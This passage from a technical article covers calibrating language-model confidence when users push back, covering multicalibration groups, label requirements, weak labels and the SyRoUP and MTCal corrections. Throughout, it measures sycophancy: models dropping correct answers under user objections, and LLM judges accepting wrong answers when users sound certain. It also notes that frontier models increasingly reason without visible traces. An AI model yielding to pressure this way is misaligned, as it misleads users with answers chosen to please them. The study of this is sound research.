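The third way is to ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as "Does the user claim relevant professional experience?" Each question defines a group that is easy to understand. Detommaso and colleagues note that asking these questions adds cost and delay when the system is in use, and that the quality of the answers depends on the model that gives them.

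Fedorova and colleagues grouped a model's written reasoning in two ways, so their results allow a rough comparison of rules with model-written labels. One set of groups came from Gemma 4 31B's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning. The other came from simple text features, which were its length and how often it contained hedges like "perhaps", contrasts like "however" and tentative phrases like "I think". On three of the four benchmarks, adding the simple features to the topic groups gave about 60% of the reduction in Brier score that the ten questions gave. On the fourth, PopQA, they gave about a fifth of it.

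The questions also worked with weaker labellers. When Qwen3-4B answered them instead of Gemma, the Brier score still improved on all four benchmarks, though usually by less.

### When the labels are wrong

Alnasser and colleagues measured how reliably a model can label replies to pushback. Llama 3.3 70B and an expert each classified whether a reply maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts had a similar kappa of 0.54, so the categories seem hard to apply. Merging them into "kept" and "dropped" raised the kappa between Llama and the expert to 0.67. Their kappa was 0.94 when they labeled whether a reply contained an explicit apology.

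Labelling errors change which groups multicalibration covers, but they don't invalidate it. If the same annotator labels the calibration data and the new conversations in the same way, confidence can be calibrated for the conversations in which the annotator says the model dropped its claim. The conversations in which the model really dropped its claim are a hidden group, for which the annotator's label is a proxy.

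Bharti and colleagues' bound gives little protection when such a group is small. On replies where the two human experts agreed, Llama's "kept" or "dropped" label matched theirs 85% of the time. Models dropped their claims in about 17% of all replies. If Llama mislabelled 15% of conversations, the bound would allow an average gap of nearly 90 points among the replies that really dropped a claim, even if confidence were perfectly calibrated on the labels. The actual gap would probably be much smaller, but the theorem can't rule out a large one. For questions with fixed options, the developer can avoid this problem by comparing the two answers directly.

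### Groups that are too coarse

Even perfectly labelled groups can hide errors if they are too broad. Fedorova and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering questions from four benchmarks. They used P(True) as the starting confidence and corrected it with the basic multicalibration algorithm, using topic groups. They then looked at new computer-security questions with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%.

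| Computer-security answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning treated several answers as plausible | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Confidence looked accurate for the topic as a whole because it was far too high for one set of answers and too low for the other. Judging from the percentages, the first set contained 34 answers and the second 53. These samples are small, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point, but a 40-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

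They next ran the algorithm with three collections of groups: topics, the ten yes-or-no questions about reasoning, and both together. The ten questions included whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Gemma answered them from the reasoning alone, without the original question or the correct answer. The table gives Brier scores on new questions.

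| Benchmark | No groups | Topics | Reasoning | Topics and reasoning | Reduction from adding reasoning to topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 15.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 12.4% |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 4.5% |

Grouping helped more here than it did in Detommaso and colleagues' tests. Adding the reasoning groups hardly changed calibration within topics, and on TriviaQA the error in the worst topic rose from 0.046 to 0.066, a change within the margin of error. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so most of the gain must have come from better separation.

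The reasoning groups also carried over better to new questions. Fedorova and colleagues fitted a correction on each of four benchmarks and applied it to the other three. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups improved the Brier score in all 12 cases, and using reasoning groups alone improved it further in 11. A transferred correction could still make the score worse than no correction. Corrections fitted on PopQA raised MMLU's score from 0.233 to 0.432 with topic groups and to 0.240 with reasoning groups.

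None of these benchmarks included a user who disagreed, but the method could apply to pushback. A developer might group conversations by whether the model's reasoning gives a new argument for changing its answer or mentions only the user's objection. The written reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, as long as its features predict errors. However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

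### When an extra group can help

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. Some groups matter in themselves, such as medical questions, where people need to be able to trust the confidence. Others are useful only because they reveal errors. The researchers call a collection of extra groups "internally important" if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- At some step of the algorithm, an extra group offers a patch that would correct a larger error than any patch from the original groups.
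- After the algorithm has finished with the original groups, confidence is still miscalibrated on an extra group.

A proof shows that extra groups can lower the final Brier score only if they are internally important. If neither condition holds, the algorithm makes the same patches with or without the extra groups. The proof covers algorithms that always make the most valuable available patch and lower the Brier score with each patch, and it assumes ties go to the original groups.

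Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee an improvement, as one of their examples shows. The example has three equally large sets of conversations. In the first, all answers are correct and the model's confidence is 0.20. In the second, no answers are correct and its confidence is 0.80. In the third, 60% of answers are correct and its confidence is 0.20. If the only group contains the first two sets, the algorithm corrects the confidence to 1 in the first set and 0 in the second but leaves it at 0.20 in the third, which gives an overall Brier score of 0.13.

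Adding a group that contains all the conversations makes the most valuable patch the one for every answer with confidence 0.20. This patch raises the first and third sets to 0.80, their average accuracy. The second set is already at 0.80, so the algorithm can no longer distinguish the three sets by their confidence. The average errors in both groups are now within the example's loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops. The Brier score is 0.32, better than the original 0.56 but much worse than the 0.13 without the extra group. Developers should therefore compare results on held-out conversations with and without a candidate group.

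### A set of groups for pushback

The following groups are a reasonable starting point for a system that answers questions with fixed options. The corrector can identify all of them when it answers.

| Context group | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| All conversations | Keeps confidence calibrated overall |
| The user has neither objected nor suggested an answer | Stops errors in ordinary conversations from cancelling those in disputes |
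| The model kept its answer after an objection | Keeping an answer can itself be evidence about whether it is right |
| The model switched to the user's answer | The answer is now right only if the user is |
| The model's own first answer matched the user's | Independent agreement is better evidence than agreement after giving way |
| The user named an alternative | A named answer can produce many more flips than a bare objection |
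| The user claimed to be certain | Claimed certainty can change the model's behaviour and may say something about the user's accuracy |
| The user claimed expertise | The claim may predict whether the user is right |
| The user has objected more than once | Repetition can change answers without adding evidence |
| The model switched, and the user claimed to be certain | Calibration on the two separate groups doesn't guarantee calibration on their overlap |

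Turn number may affect calibration even without repeated objections. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a model's own earlier replies change its confidence, using follow-up questions that neither agree nor disagree with the model. A separate group for long conversations without pushback would help distinguish this drift from the effect of objections.

Grouping conversations by whether the model kept or switched its answer is likely to matter most, but the right correction depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues' flip rates give a rough illustration. Suppose the first answer is right 70% of the time and the user always objects, naming a wrong option when the model is right and the right option when it is wrong. If we ignore changes from one wrong answer to another, Qwen2.5-3B would be right in about 43% of the conversations where it switched and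 86% of those where it kept its answer. Qwen3-4B would be right in about 92% of the conversations where it switched and 80% of those where it didn't. Confidence after a switch should therefore be low for Qwen2.5-3B and high for Qwen3-4B.

A developer can use Fedorova and colleagues' second condition to decide whether to add further groups, such as conversations where the user asserted something and those where the user asked a question. After fitting the correction on the existing groups, the developer checks on held-out conversations whether confidence is still wrong in each candidate group. If it isn't, the developer can usually leave that group out, which avoids having to label more conversations.

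## How much labelled data the guarantee needs

Every group that a developer adds needs graded conversations. The basic cost is the number of labels it takes to estimate a single accuracy rate. In a random sample of $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error for the share that are correct is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which falls to five percentage points when $n$ is 385.

Suppose a developer records five yes-or-no attributes of each conversation, such as whether the user claimed to be certain. These combine into $2^5 = 32$ kinds of conversation. Estimating accuracy at ten confidence levels in each kind takes 320 estimates, or about 123,000 labels, even if the conversations are spread evenly.

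Multicalibration on the five attributes needs fewer labels, because it only requires calibration within each of the five groups, and one label counts towards every group the conversation belongs to. If each attribute holds in half of the conversations and confidence is spread evenly over ten levels, each group has a twentieth of all conversations at each level. About 7,700 labels then provide 385 for every estimate. However, errors can remain in the combinations of attributes that the developer left out.

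The figure of 7,700 is too low in one respect. With 50 separate estimates at 95% confidence, two or three will be off by more than five points by chance, and the algorithm searches for the largest apparent errors. For 95% confidence that all 50 are within five points, each needs about 1,080 labels, which brings the total to about 21,700. The number of labels needed per estimate grows slowly as more estimates are added. Even 5,000 simultaneous estimates would need only about 1,950 labels each, which is why theoretical bounds usually depend on the logarithm of the number of groups.

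### How the requirement grows with precision

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) shows how fast the number of labels must grow as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A group's error is its average gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by its share of all conversations, and no group's error may exceed $\varepsilon$. The result assumes that the labelled cases are independent and come from the same population as future ones.

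Ordinary calibration needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels, because a developer could give every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's measured accuracy, and would then have only one rate to estimate. Multicalibration needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ labels, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching $\varepsilon = 0.05$ takes 400 labels for ordinary calibration and 8,000 for multicalibration. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the figures are 1,600 and 64,000.

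If the collection of groups $\mathcal{G}$ stays fixed, the exponent returns to 2. The $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups divide conversations into at most $2^{|\mathcal{G}|}$ cells, and the developer can set the confidence in each cell to the accuracy measured there. This takes up to about $2^{|\mathcal{G}|}\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels. It needs fewer labels than the 320 estimates above because it ignores the model's original confidence and gives every answer in a cell the same number.

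### Why the cube is unavoidable

To prove that no method can do better than $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in general, Collina and colleagues built a population that is hard to learn. In terms of conversations, it has about $1/\varepsilon$ equally common kinds, ordered so that accuracy rises from each kind to the next like a staircase. Each step is slightly higher or lower than expected, by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, and the pattern of these shifts is hidden. The groups are few, but combinations of them approximate every rule of the form "the first $j$ kinds". The proof has three steps:

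1. **Low multicalibration error forces accurate confidence for almost every kind.** Because accuracy rises along the staircase, any given confidence value is too high for the kinds below some point and too low for those above it. The groups can detect a split at any point, so the two errors can't cancel.
2. **Such accurate confidence reveals the hidden pattern.** The possible patterns all differ from one another in a large fraction of the steps, so only one of them fits.
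3. **Finding the pattern takes many labels.** It contains about $1/\varepsilon$ bits of information, and each label supplies only about $\varepsilon^2$ bits because the shifts are so small. Dividing the first number by the second gives $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

The result agrees with a direct count, since there are $1/\varepsilon$ rates to estimate and each takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels. But it describes a worst case. There is no evidence that real disputes with users form a staircase like this, and an easier population may need far fewer labels.

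The exponent also rises if the corrector has to report more than one number. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an exponent of $d + 2$ for $d$ averages predicted together. If a system gave calibrated probabilities for both its own answer and the user's, the labelled data it needed would therefore scale as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, which is 160,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

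### Which methods reach the limit

The guarantee for the original algorithm was much weaker. Converted to the same measure of error, it required about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ labels, which is 1.28 billion at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Later methods reduced this to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and then $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The 1.28 billion figure is an upper bound, so the original algorithm may need fewer labels. Part of the figure comes from converting between two definitions that treat rare groups differently.

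Unlike patching, the first method to reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ goes through the labelled cases one at a time, updates its prediction rule after each, and then averages all the rules. The average is a randomised predictor, so the same conversation could get a confidence of 0.60 on one occasion and 0.70 on another.

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which fixing a predictor's random choices in advance destroys its calibration. Suppose two conversations are equally common, and the model is always wrong in the first and always right in the second. In the first, the predictor gives a confidence of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. In the second, it gives 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Answers given a confidence of 1/3 are right a third of the time, and those given 2/3 are right two-thirds of the time,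 so calibration is perfect. But if the choice between the two values is fixed for each conversation, the ECE is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth avoid this by estimating accuracy directly for contexts that recur in the data. The more often a context appears, the closer its random values must be to the estimate, so it matters less which one the method finally fixes. Their predictor always gives the same conversation the same confidence and needs about $\varepsilon^{-3} + \varepsilon^{-2}\log|\mathcal{G}|$ labels. The boosting methods that developers are more likely to run have weaker known guarantees, which require around $\varepsilon^{-4}$ labels according to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon.

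### Few groups or many

The formulas give a rough idea of when it is better to measure every cell separately. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and natural logarithms, and ignores constants and other logarithmic factors.

| Groups | One rate per cell: $2^{\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Collina and colleagues: $\varepsilon^{-3}\log\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert$ | Noarov and Roth: $\varepsilon^{-3} + \varepsilon^{-2}\log\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert$ |
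|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,200 | 8,800 | 8,400 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 11,100 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 12,800 | 12,900 | 8,600 |
| 6 | 25,600 | 14,300 | 8,700 |
| 10 | 409,600 | 18,400 | 8,900 |

Measuring every cell takes about as much labelled data as Collina and colleagues' bound at five groups, and it starts to need more than Noarov and Roth's bound between four and five. These crossing points are sensitive to the constants hidden in the bounds. If the constant in Collina and colleagues' bound were ten times larger than the one for cells, the crossing with that bound would move to almost nine groups. The cell count is also only an upper limit. Of the ten groups suggested earlier for pushback, one contains every conversation and another is the overlap of two others, so at most 256 of the 1,024 combinations can occur.

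The table is therefore a reliable guide to how the number of labels needed grows, but not to how many a practitioner should collect. With separate cells, each new attribute can double that number, while in the other two columns it adds little. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number by four for separate cells and by about eight for the other two columns.

Some developers will want the software to search for groups instead of listing them, for example by considering every small decision tree over the conversation's features. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studied methods that search such a collection only by repeatedly calling a learning routine that returns the group that best fits the current errors. These methods need about $d\varepsilon^{-3}$ labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the collection is.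 A method that could check every group would need about $\varepsilon^{-3} + d\varepsilon^{-2}$. With $d = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this means 160,000 labels instead of 16,000, again ignoring constants.

Checking a finished corrector can take fewer labels. Okoroafor's bound for estimating its multicalibration error is about $(d + m)\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels, where $m$ is the number of confidence values it can output. For ten groups, $d$ is at most 3, so checking a corrector with ten confidence values would take about 5,200 labels.

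Developers can also use fewer labels if they accept a weaker guarantee. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) analysed predictors that are calibrated overall and have the right average confidence in each group. For a moderate number of groups, these need about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ labels, or about 1,800 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and somewhat more if the predictor can't be randomised.

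The weaker guarantee can hold even when the model's confidence is miscalibrated under pushback. Suppose half of all conversations include pushback, and in both halves the model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.80 and the rest 0.20. Without pushback, every answer at 0.80 is right and every answer at 0.20 is wrong. With pushback, 60% of answers at 0.80 and 40% of answers at 0.20 are right. Confidence is then calibrated overall, and its average of 0.50 matches the accuracy in both groups, but a disputed answer with confidence 0.80 is right only 60% of the time.

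### Rare groups

The patching algorithm's tolerance $\alpha$ applies to each group's weighted squared error, so it permits larger errors in rarer groups. Dividing by the group's share of all conversations, $P(g)$, gives the limit within the group:

$$\text{average squared error in } g \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{P(g)}.$$

The square root of this limit is the typical error that the guarantee permits. With $\alpha = 0.001$:

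| Group's share of conversations | Permitted squared error | Typical error permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 1% | 0.1 | 32 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | No limit |

Limiting the 1% group's calibration error to five points would require an $\alpha$ forty times smaller. Collina and colleagues' measure has the same weakness. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, any group with less than 5% of conversations passes, however wrong its confidence is.

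The guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoids this weakness but needs many more labels when the smallest group is rare. According to Collina and colleagues' summary, the number of labels scales with the smallest group's share to the power $-3/2$, so a smallest group of 1% requires about 32 times as many labels as one of 10%.

These bounds assume that the developer grades a random sample. Finding 385 conversations at each of ten confidence levels in a group that makes up 1% of conversations would then mean grading about 385,000. But a conversation's group is known before grading, so the developer can filter for a group, such as users who claim medical expertise, and grade only 3,850 conversations from it. When fitting the broader groups, the developer has to give these extra conversations less weight, or they will count for more than their real share.

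### Twenty objections to one question

Simulated users make it easy to generate conversations. A developer can take 1,000 questions with known answers, write 20 objections to the model's answer to each, and get 20,000 labelled conversations. These samples are not independent, because the 20 conversations about a question tend to have similar outcomes. The model will probably keep its answer after most of the objections if it is reliable on the subject, and may change it after most of them if the answer was close to random. An error in the answer key also affects all 20 labels for that question.

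A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss. If each question has $m$ conversations and the correctness of any two of them has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ conversations are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating accuracy. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 20,000 conversations are worth about 1,900. Writing more objections hardly helps, because at this correlation a question can never be worth more than two independent conversations. New questions add much more information.

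In Kim and colleagues' medical study, each model's 3,588 disputed answers come from only 897 separate clinical cases, with four objections to each case.

Repeated objections are more useful for comparing contexts. If a tentative user and a confident user object to the same questions, question difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between them. This makes it efficient to find which attributes need their own group. But multicalibration also requires estimating the accuracy rate itself, which depends more on the number of questions.

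The dependence also affects testing. If some objections to a question are in the calibration data and others are in the test data, the correction may do well on the test partly because it was already fitted to that question. All the conversations about one question should therefore be on the same side of the split.

### Labels without an answer key

Many disputes concern questions with no answer key, and hiring experts to label the answers is expensive. A developer may still have weaker information, such as a set of answers that later turned out to be correct. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error from such data.

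One of their settings has a sample of positive cases, a sample of unlabelled cases and a known overall rate of positives. Here, a positive is a correct answer. Let $S$ be the conversations in one group at one confidence level. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S) = \frac{P(\text{correct}) \times P(S \mid \text{correct})}{P(S)}.$$

Suppose 70% of all answers are correct, and $S$ contains the disputed answers with confidence 0.80. If $S$ contains 5% of the known correct answers and 5% of the unlabelled ones, we can calculate its accuracy without anyone having graded a wrong answer. It is 0.70 × 0.05/0.05, or 70%, so confidence is ten points too high.

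The calculation assumes that the developer knows the overall accuracy and that the known correct answers are a random sample of all correct answers. Any error in the overall accuracy carries over to every group. User approval is unlikely to provide a random sample, because people will often approve an answer that was changed to agree with them, whether or not it is correct.

Another of Futami and Ishida's settings uses two pools of answers with known, different accuracies and no labels on individual answers. Each pool is a known mix of right and wrong answers, which gives two equations that can be solved for how each kind is distributed. This works only if right answers have the same distribution in both pools, and wrong answers do too. A pool with pushback and a pool without it would not meet this condition, because the conversations differ.

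Futami and Ishida report that estimates from weak labels can track those from clean labels, and that weak labels can improve calibration even in models trained on clean labels. The estimates still depend on knowing how the weak labels arose.

A language model that grades answers is another source of imperfect labels. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. In a group with a true accuracy of 50%, it will accept 55% of answers. A developer who knows both rates can recover the truth:

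$$\frac{0.55 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.50.$$

Dividing by 0.70 also magnifies random error, so this estimate needs about twice as many labels as human grading without mistakes would.

Sycophancy in the judge is a more serious problem. If the judge reads the whole conversation and accepts 40% of wrong answers when the user sounds certain, it will accept 65% of all answers in that group. The same correction then gives an accuracy of 64% instead of the correct 50%. Collecting more labels from the judge would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. The developer can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the question and the final answer. Experts should still grade a sample in each important group, because the judge's error rates may differ between groups for other reasons.

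### Whether to spend labels on training instead

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether correction makes up for the loss of the training data held back for it. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 groups in each dataset. They varied the share held back and measured a smoothed version of ECE in the worst group.

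On tabular data, simple neural networks trained in the usual way were about as well calibrated in their worst group as the corrected versions. Correction did help models with poor overall calibration, such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much without using the groups.

Holding back labels for correction sometimes made the model less accurate. For a neural network on mortgage data, calibration for the worst group was best when 40% of the data was used for correction. Accuracy was highest at 10%, about two points above its level at 40%.

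Multicalibration reduced the worst group's error in five of six image and text experiments, but it wasn't always the best method, as the two text results below show.

| Model and task | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On the product reviews, multicalibration also lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. The largest language model in the study had 90 million parameters, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

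Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results for correction in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. They found that training alone often left groups miscalibrated. Their method fits many two-level decision trees in a single step, using the original confidence and the group labels as inputs. It matched or beat earlier multicalibration algorithms. Their proof assumes that running the method a second time would barely reduce the squared error, and this assumption held in their tests. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different models and because Jin and colleagues defined about 50 groups for their census tasks.

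If an assistant is available only through a commercial interface, the developer can't retrain the model, so all the labels can be used to fit and test a correction. A developer who fits a probe has to decide how to divide the labels between training the probe and correcting its output. They could give the probe the context attributes as inputs, train it on most of the labels, and use the rest to check whether any group still needs correcting.

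That check requires conversations outside the probe's training data. Hansen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can look almost perfectly calibrated on the data it was trained on, leaving a correction algorithm no errors to find there.

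## Corrections tested so far, and what they leave wrong

Researchers have tested two post-hoc corrections that take account of the conversation. SyRoUP fits a separate curve for each type of user suggestion, and MTCal trains a probe to match the model's accuracy at each turn. Neither uses the patching algorithm, and no published study appears to have run that algorithm with kinds of pushback as its groups. The results from these two methods are therefore the closest evidence so far on whether multicalibration would work under pushback.

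### SyRoUP: a curve for each type of suggestion

Ordinary Platt scaling fits one logistic curve, with a slope $\alpha$ and an intercept $\beta$, that turns a raw signal $Z$ into a confidence $\hat p$. SyRoUP, which *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* introduced, adds terms for what the user did:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \alpha Z + \beta + \gamma_1^{\top}u + Z\,\gamma_2^{\top}u.$$

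Here $u$ has four entries, one for each type of message: no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated certainty, a suggestion from a user who is "about 20% sure", and one from a user who is "about 80% sure". The entry for the current type is 1 and the others are 0. $\gamma_1$ raises or lowers the curve for each type, and $\gamma_2$ changes its slope. Because every message has exactly one type, SyRoUP is equivalent to four separate Platt curves.

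The researchers fit the curves by maximum likelihood, which chooses the numbers that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. At the best fit the derivative with respect to each number is zero, and this gives two conditions for every type $k$:

$$\sum_{i \text{ in } k} (\hat p_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_{i \text{ in } k} Z_i\,(\hat p_i - y_i) = 0.$$

The condition on the left makes average confidence equal to accuracy within each type, so SyRoUP is multiaccurate over the four types on its calibration data. The condition on the right removes any linear trend between the raw signal and the remaining error. Neither requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level, as multicalibration does. Suppose that for one type of suggestion the raw signal takes three values, all equally common:

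| Raw signal | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 70% |

These confidences lie on a logistic curve and meet both conditions, so this is the curve SyRoUP would fit. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, but answers with confidence 0.50 are right 70% of the time. The patching algorithm would find and fix this error. If accuracy did follow a logistic curve within each type, SyRoUP would be multicalibrated over the types as well.

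The main test used the forecasting task and the same two simulated populations, one in which users' stated certainty was accurate and one in which it carried no information. The table gives the share of the variance in correctness that confidence explained. A constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy would score zero, and anything less informative would score below zero.

| Raw signal | Accurate certainty: Platt | Accurate certainty: SyRoUP | Uninformative certainty: Platt | Uninformative certainty: SyRoUP |
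|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.55% | 5.01% | −0.14% | 0.19% |
| Token probability, with a prompt that asks for confidence | −0.18% | 1.35% | −0.35% | −0.70% |
| Stated confidence | 2.13% | 3.53% | 2.46% | 1.85% |

SyRoUP helped with all three signals when users' certainty was accurate. When their certainty was inaccurate, two of the three scores got slightly worse, though by less than they varied between random splits of the data.

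A rough calculation suggests that most of the gain came from the type of message, not from a better reading of the model's own signal. On average, the four forecasting models were right 86% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% of the time after a wrong one. If users are right as often as their stated confidence implies, the model should be right about 73% of the time after suggestions from users who say they are 80% sure, and about 34% of the time after suggestions from users who say they are 20% sure. The type of message alone would then explain about 8% of the variance, a little more than SyRoUP's 5.01% (standard deviation 2.3 points across 20 splits). In the other population, every type of suggestion leads to about the same accuracy, so the type should explain almost nothing, and SyRoUP's score was close to zero.

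The same figures suggest that SyRoUP should also group forecasts by whether they match the user's suggestion. When a user is 80% sure of a suggestion and that confidence is accurate, a forecast that matches the suggestion should be right about 81% of the time, and one that contradicts it about 27%. SyRoUP assigns both forecasts to the same type, although the corrector has the information needed to separate them.

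On the question-answering task, SyRoUP scored about one point higher than Platt scaling when every user suggestion was wrong (7.3% against 6.5%) and about eleven points higher when every suggestion was right (13.1% against 2.0%). These scores combine calibration with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show how well calibrated SyRoUP was for each type of message. Users made their suggestions along with the question, so the test doesn't cover users who object after the model has answered.

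### MTCal: a probe trained turn by turn

Zhang and colleagues tested their correction on conversations in which the user does object afterwards. MTCal is a small neural network that reads the language model's last-layer activations, averaged over the tokens, and outputs a confidence. To train it, the researchers sort the answers at each turn into bins by their uncorrected confidence, which is the length-adjusted likelihood, and measure the accuracy in each bin. The network then learns to output that accuracy. For each answer, its loss is

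$$\bigl(c_{i,t} - A_{t,k}\bigr)^2,$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the network's confidence at turn $t$ of conversation $i$, and $A_{t,k}$ is the accuracy of the bin $k$ that contains the answer. Training minimises the average of this loss, taken first over the turns of each conversation and then over all conversations.

If the network matched every target exactly, its confidence on the training data would be calibrated at every turn and confidence level. For example, answers with confidence 0.60 at the second turn would be right 60% of the time. This is multicalibration with the turns as the groups. No theorem guarantees that the trained network matches the targets this closely, or that the calibration would hold in new conversations. The groups are also few and don't overlap. MTCal has no separate target for users who claim to be certain, or for answers that the model has changed.

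For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with bins that pooled all turns. Two answers with the same likelihood then have the same target, even if one came before the user objected and the other after. The table shows five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with ECE in percent.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected, turn 2 | Pooled probe, all turns | Pooled probe, turn 2 | MTCal, all turns | MTCal, turn 2 |
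|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 26.4 | 8.4 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 21.6 | 6.2 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 24.2 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SciQ | 21.1 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 15.5 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 4.7 | 9.2 |

The pooled probe shows that good average calibration can hide poor calibration in a particular context. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the pooled probe and MTCal had the same ECE over all turns, 5.7%, but immediately after the user's first objection, the pooled probe's error was 14.5% and MTCal's was 5.3%.

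Errors in the opposite direction at other turns can cancel the second-turn error in the overall figure, as in the running example, or better-calibrated turns can dilute it. The published figures don't show how much each effect contributes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that calibration at every turn implies calibration overall, but the pooled probe shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

Grouping by turn improved the Brier score much less than it improved the second-turn ECE. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score over all turns was 0.222 without correction, 0.226 with the pooled probe and 0.200 with MTCal. Most of the remaining Brier score comes from variation in outcomes that the confidence doesn't explain.

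Removing the conversation before scoring achieved part of the same result without any labels. It lowered Llama's second-turn ECE on TriviaQA from 26.4% to 8.1%. This rescoring did about as well as MTCal for Gemma but much worse for Qwen, where its ECE was 24.7% and MTCal's was 3.1%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that raw confidence was also better calibrated when the prompt presented the answer as the user's instead of the model's own. Developers should probably try such changes before they use labels to fit a correction.

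Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about current assistants:

- **Models.** All three were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and MTCal, like any probe, needs access to their activations.
- **Grading.** GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each answer was correct. It saw only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, so the user's objections couldn't sway it. Its mistakes still affect both the training targets and the test results.
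- **When conversations ended.** Each conversation stopped once the model changed its answer, or after five turns. Later turns therefore include only conversations in which the model had held firm until then, and there is no data on users who go on to dispute the new answer.
- **Objections.** The training and test conversations drew on the same eight messages.

The prompt also limited every reply to four words, which probably affected how often pushback helped. *Room to Reconsider* compared short and long replies to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on MMLU, and accuracy fell by about a point. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%, and accuracy rose by nearly six points. A confidence correction fitted to four-word replies could therefore underestimate the accuracy of a model that has room to reason.

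### Exact confidence in the wrong answers

Even a perfect correction changes only the model's confidence, so it can't recover right answers lost to pushback. In the running example, a corrected confidence of 0.50 after pushback is exact, because 250 of the 500 answers are right. But if 450 would have been right without pushback, the model still gives 200 fewer right answers.

Better groups can make the number far more useful without recovering any of those answers. Suppose the model abandoned 220 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and 20 of the 30 changed to the right answer:

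| After pushback, the model | Conversations | First answer right | Final answer right | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its answer | 250 | 230 | 230 | 0.92 |
| Changed its answer | 250 | 220 | 20 | 0.08 |

With these two groups, the Brier score for the 500 conversations falls from 0.25 to 0.07. A user who sees a confidence of 0.08 will probably look elsewhere for an answer. Accuracy is still 50%, because the correction doesn't change any of the answers.

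### Information the score no longer contains

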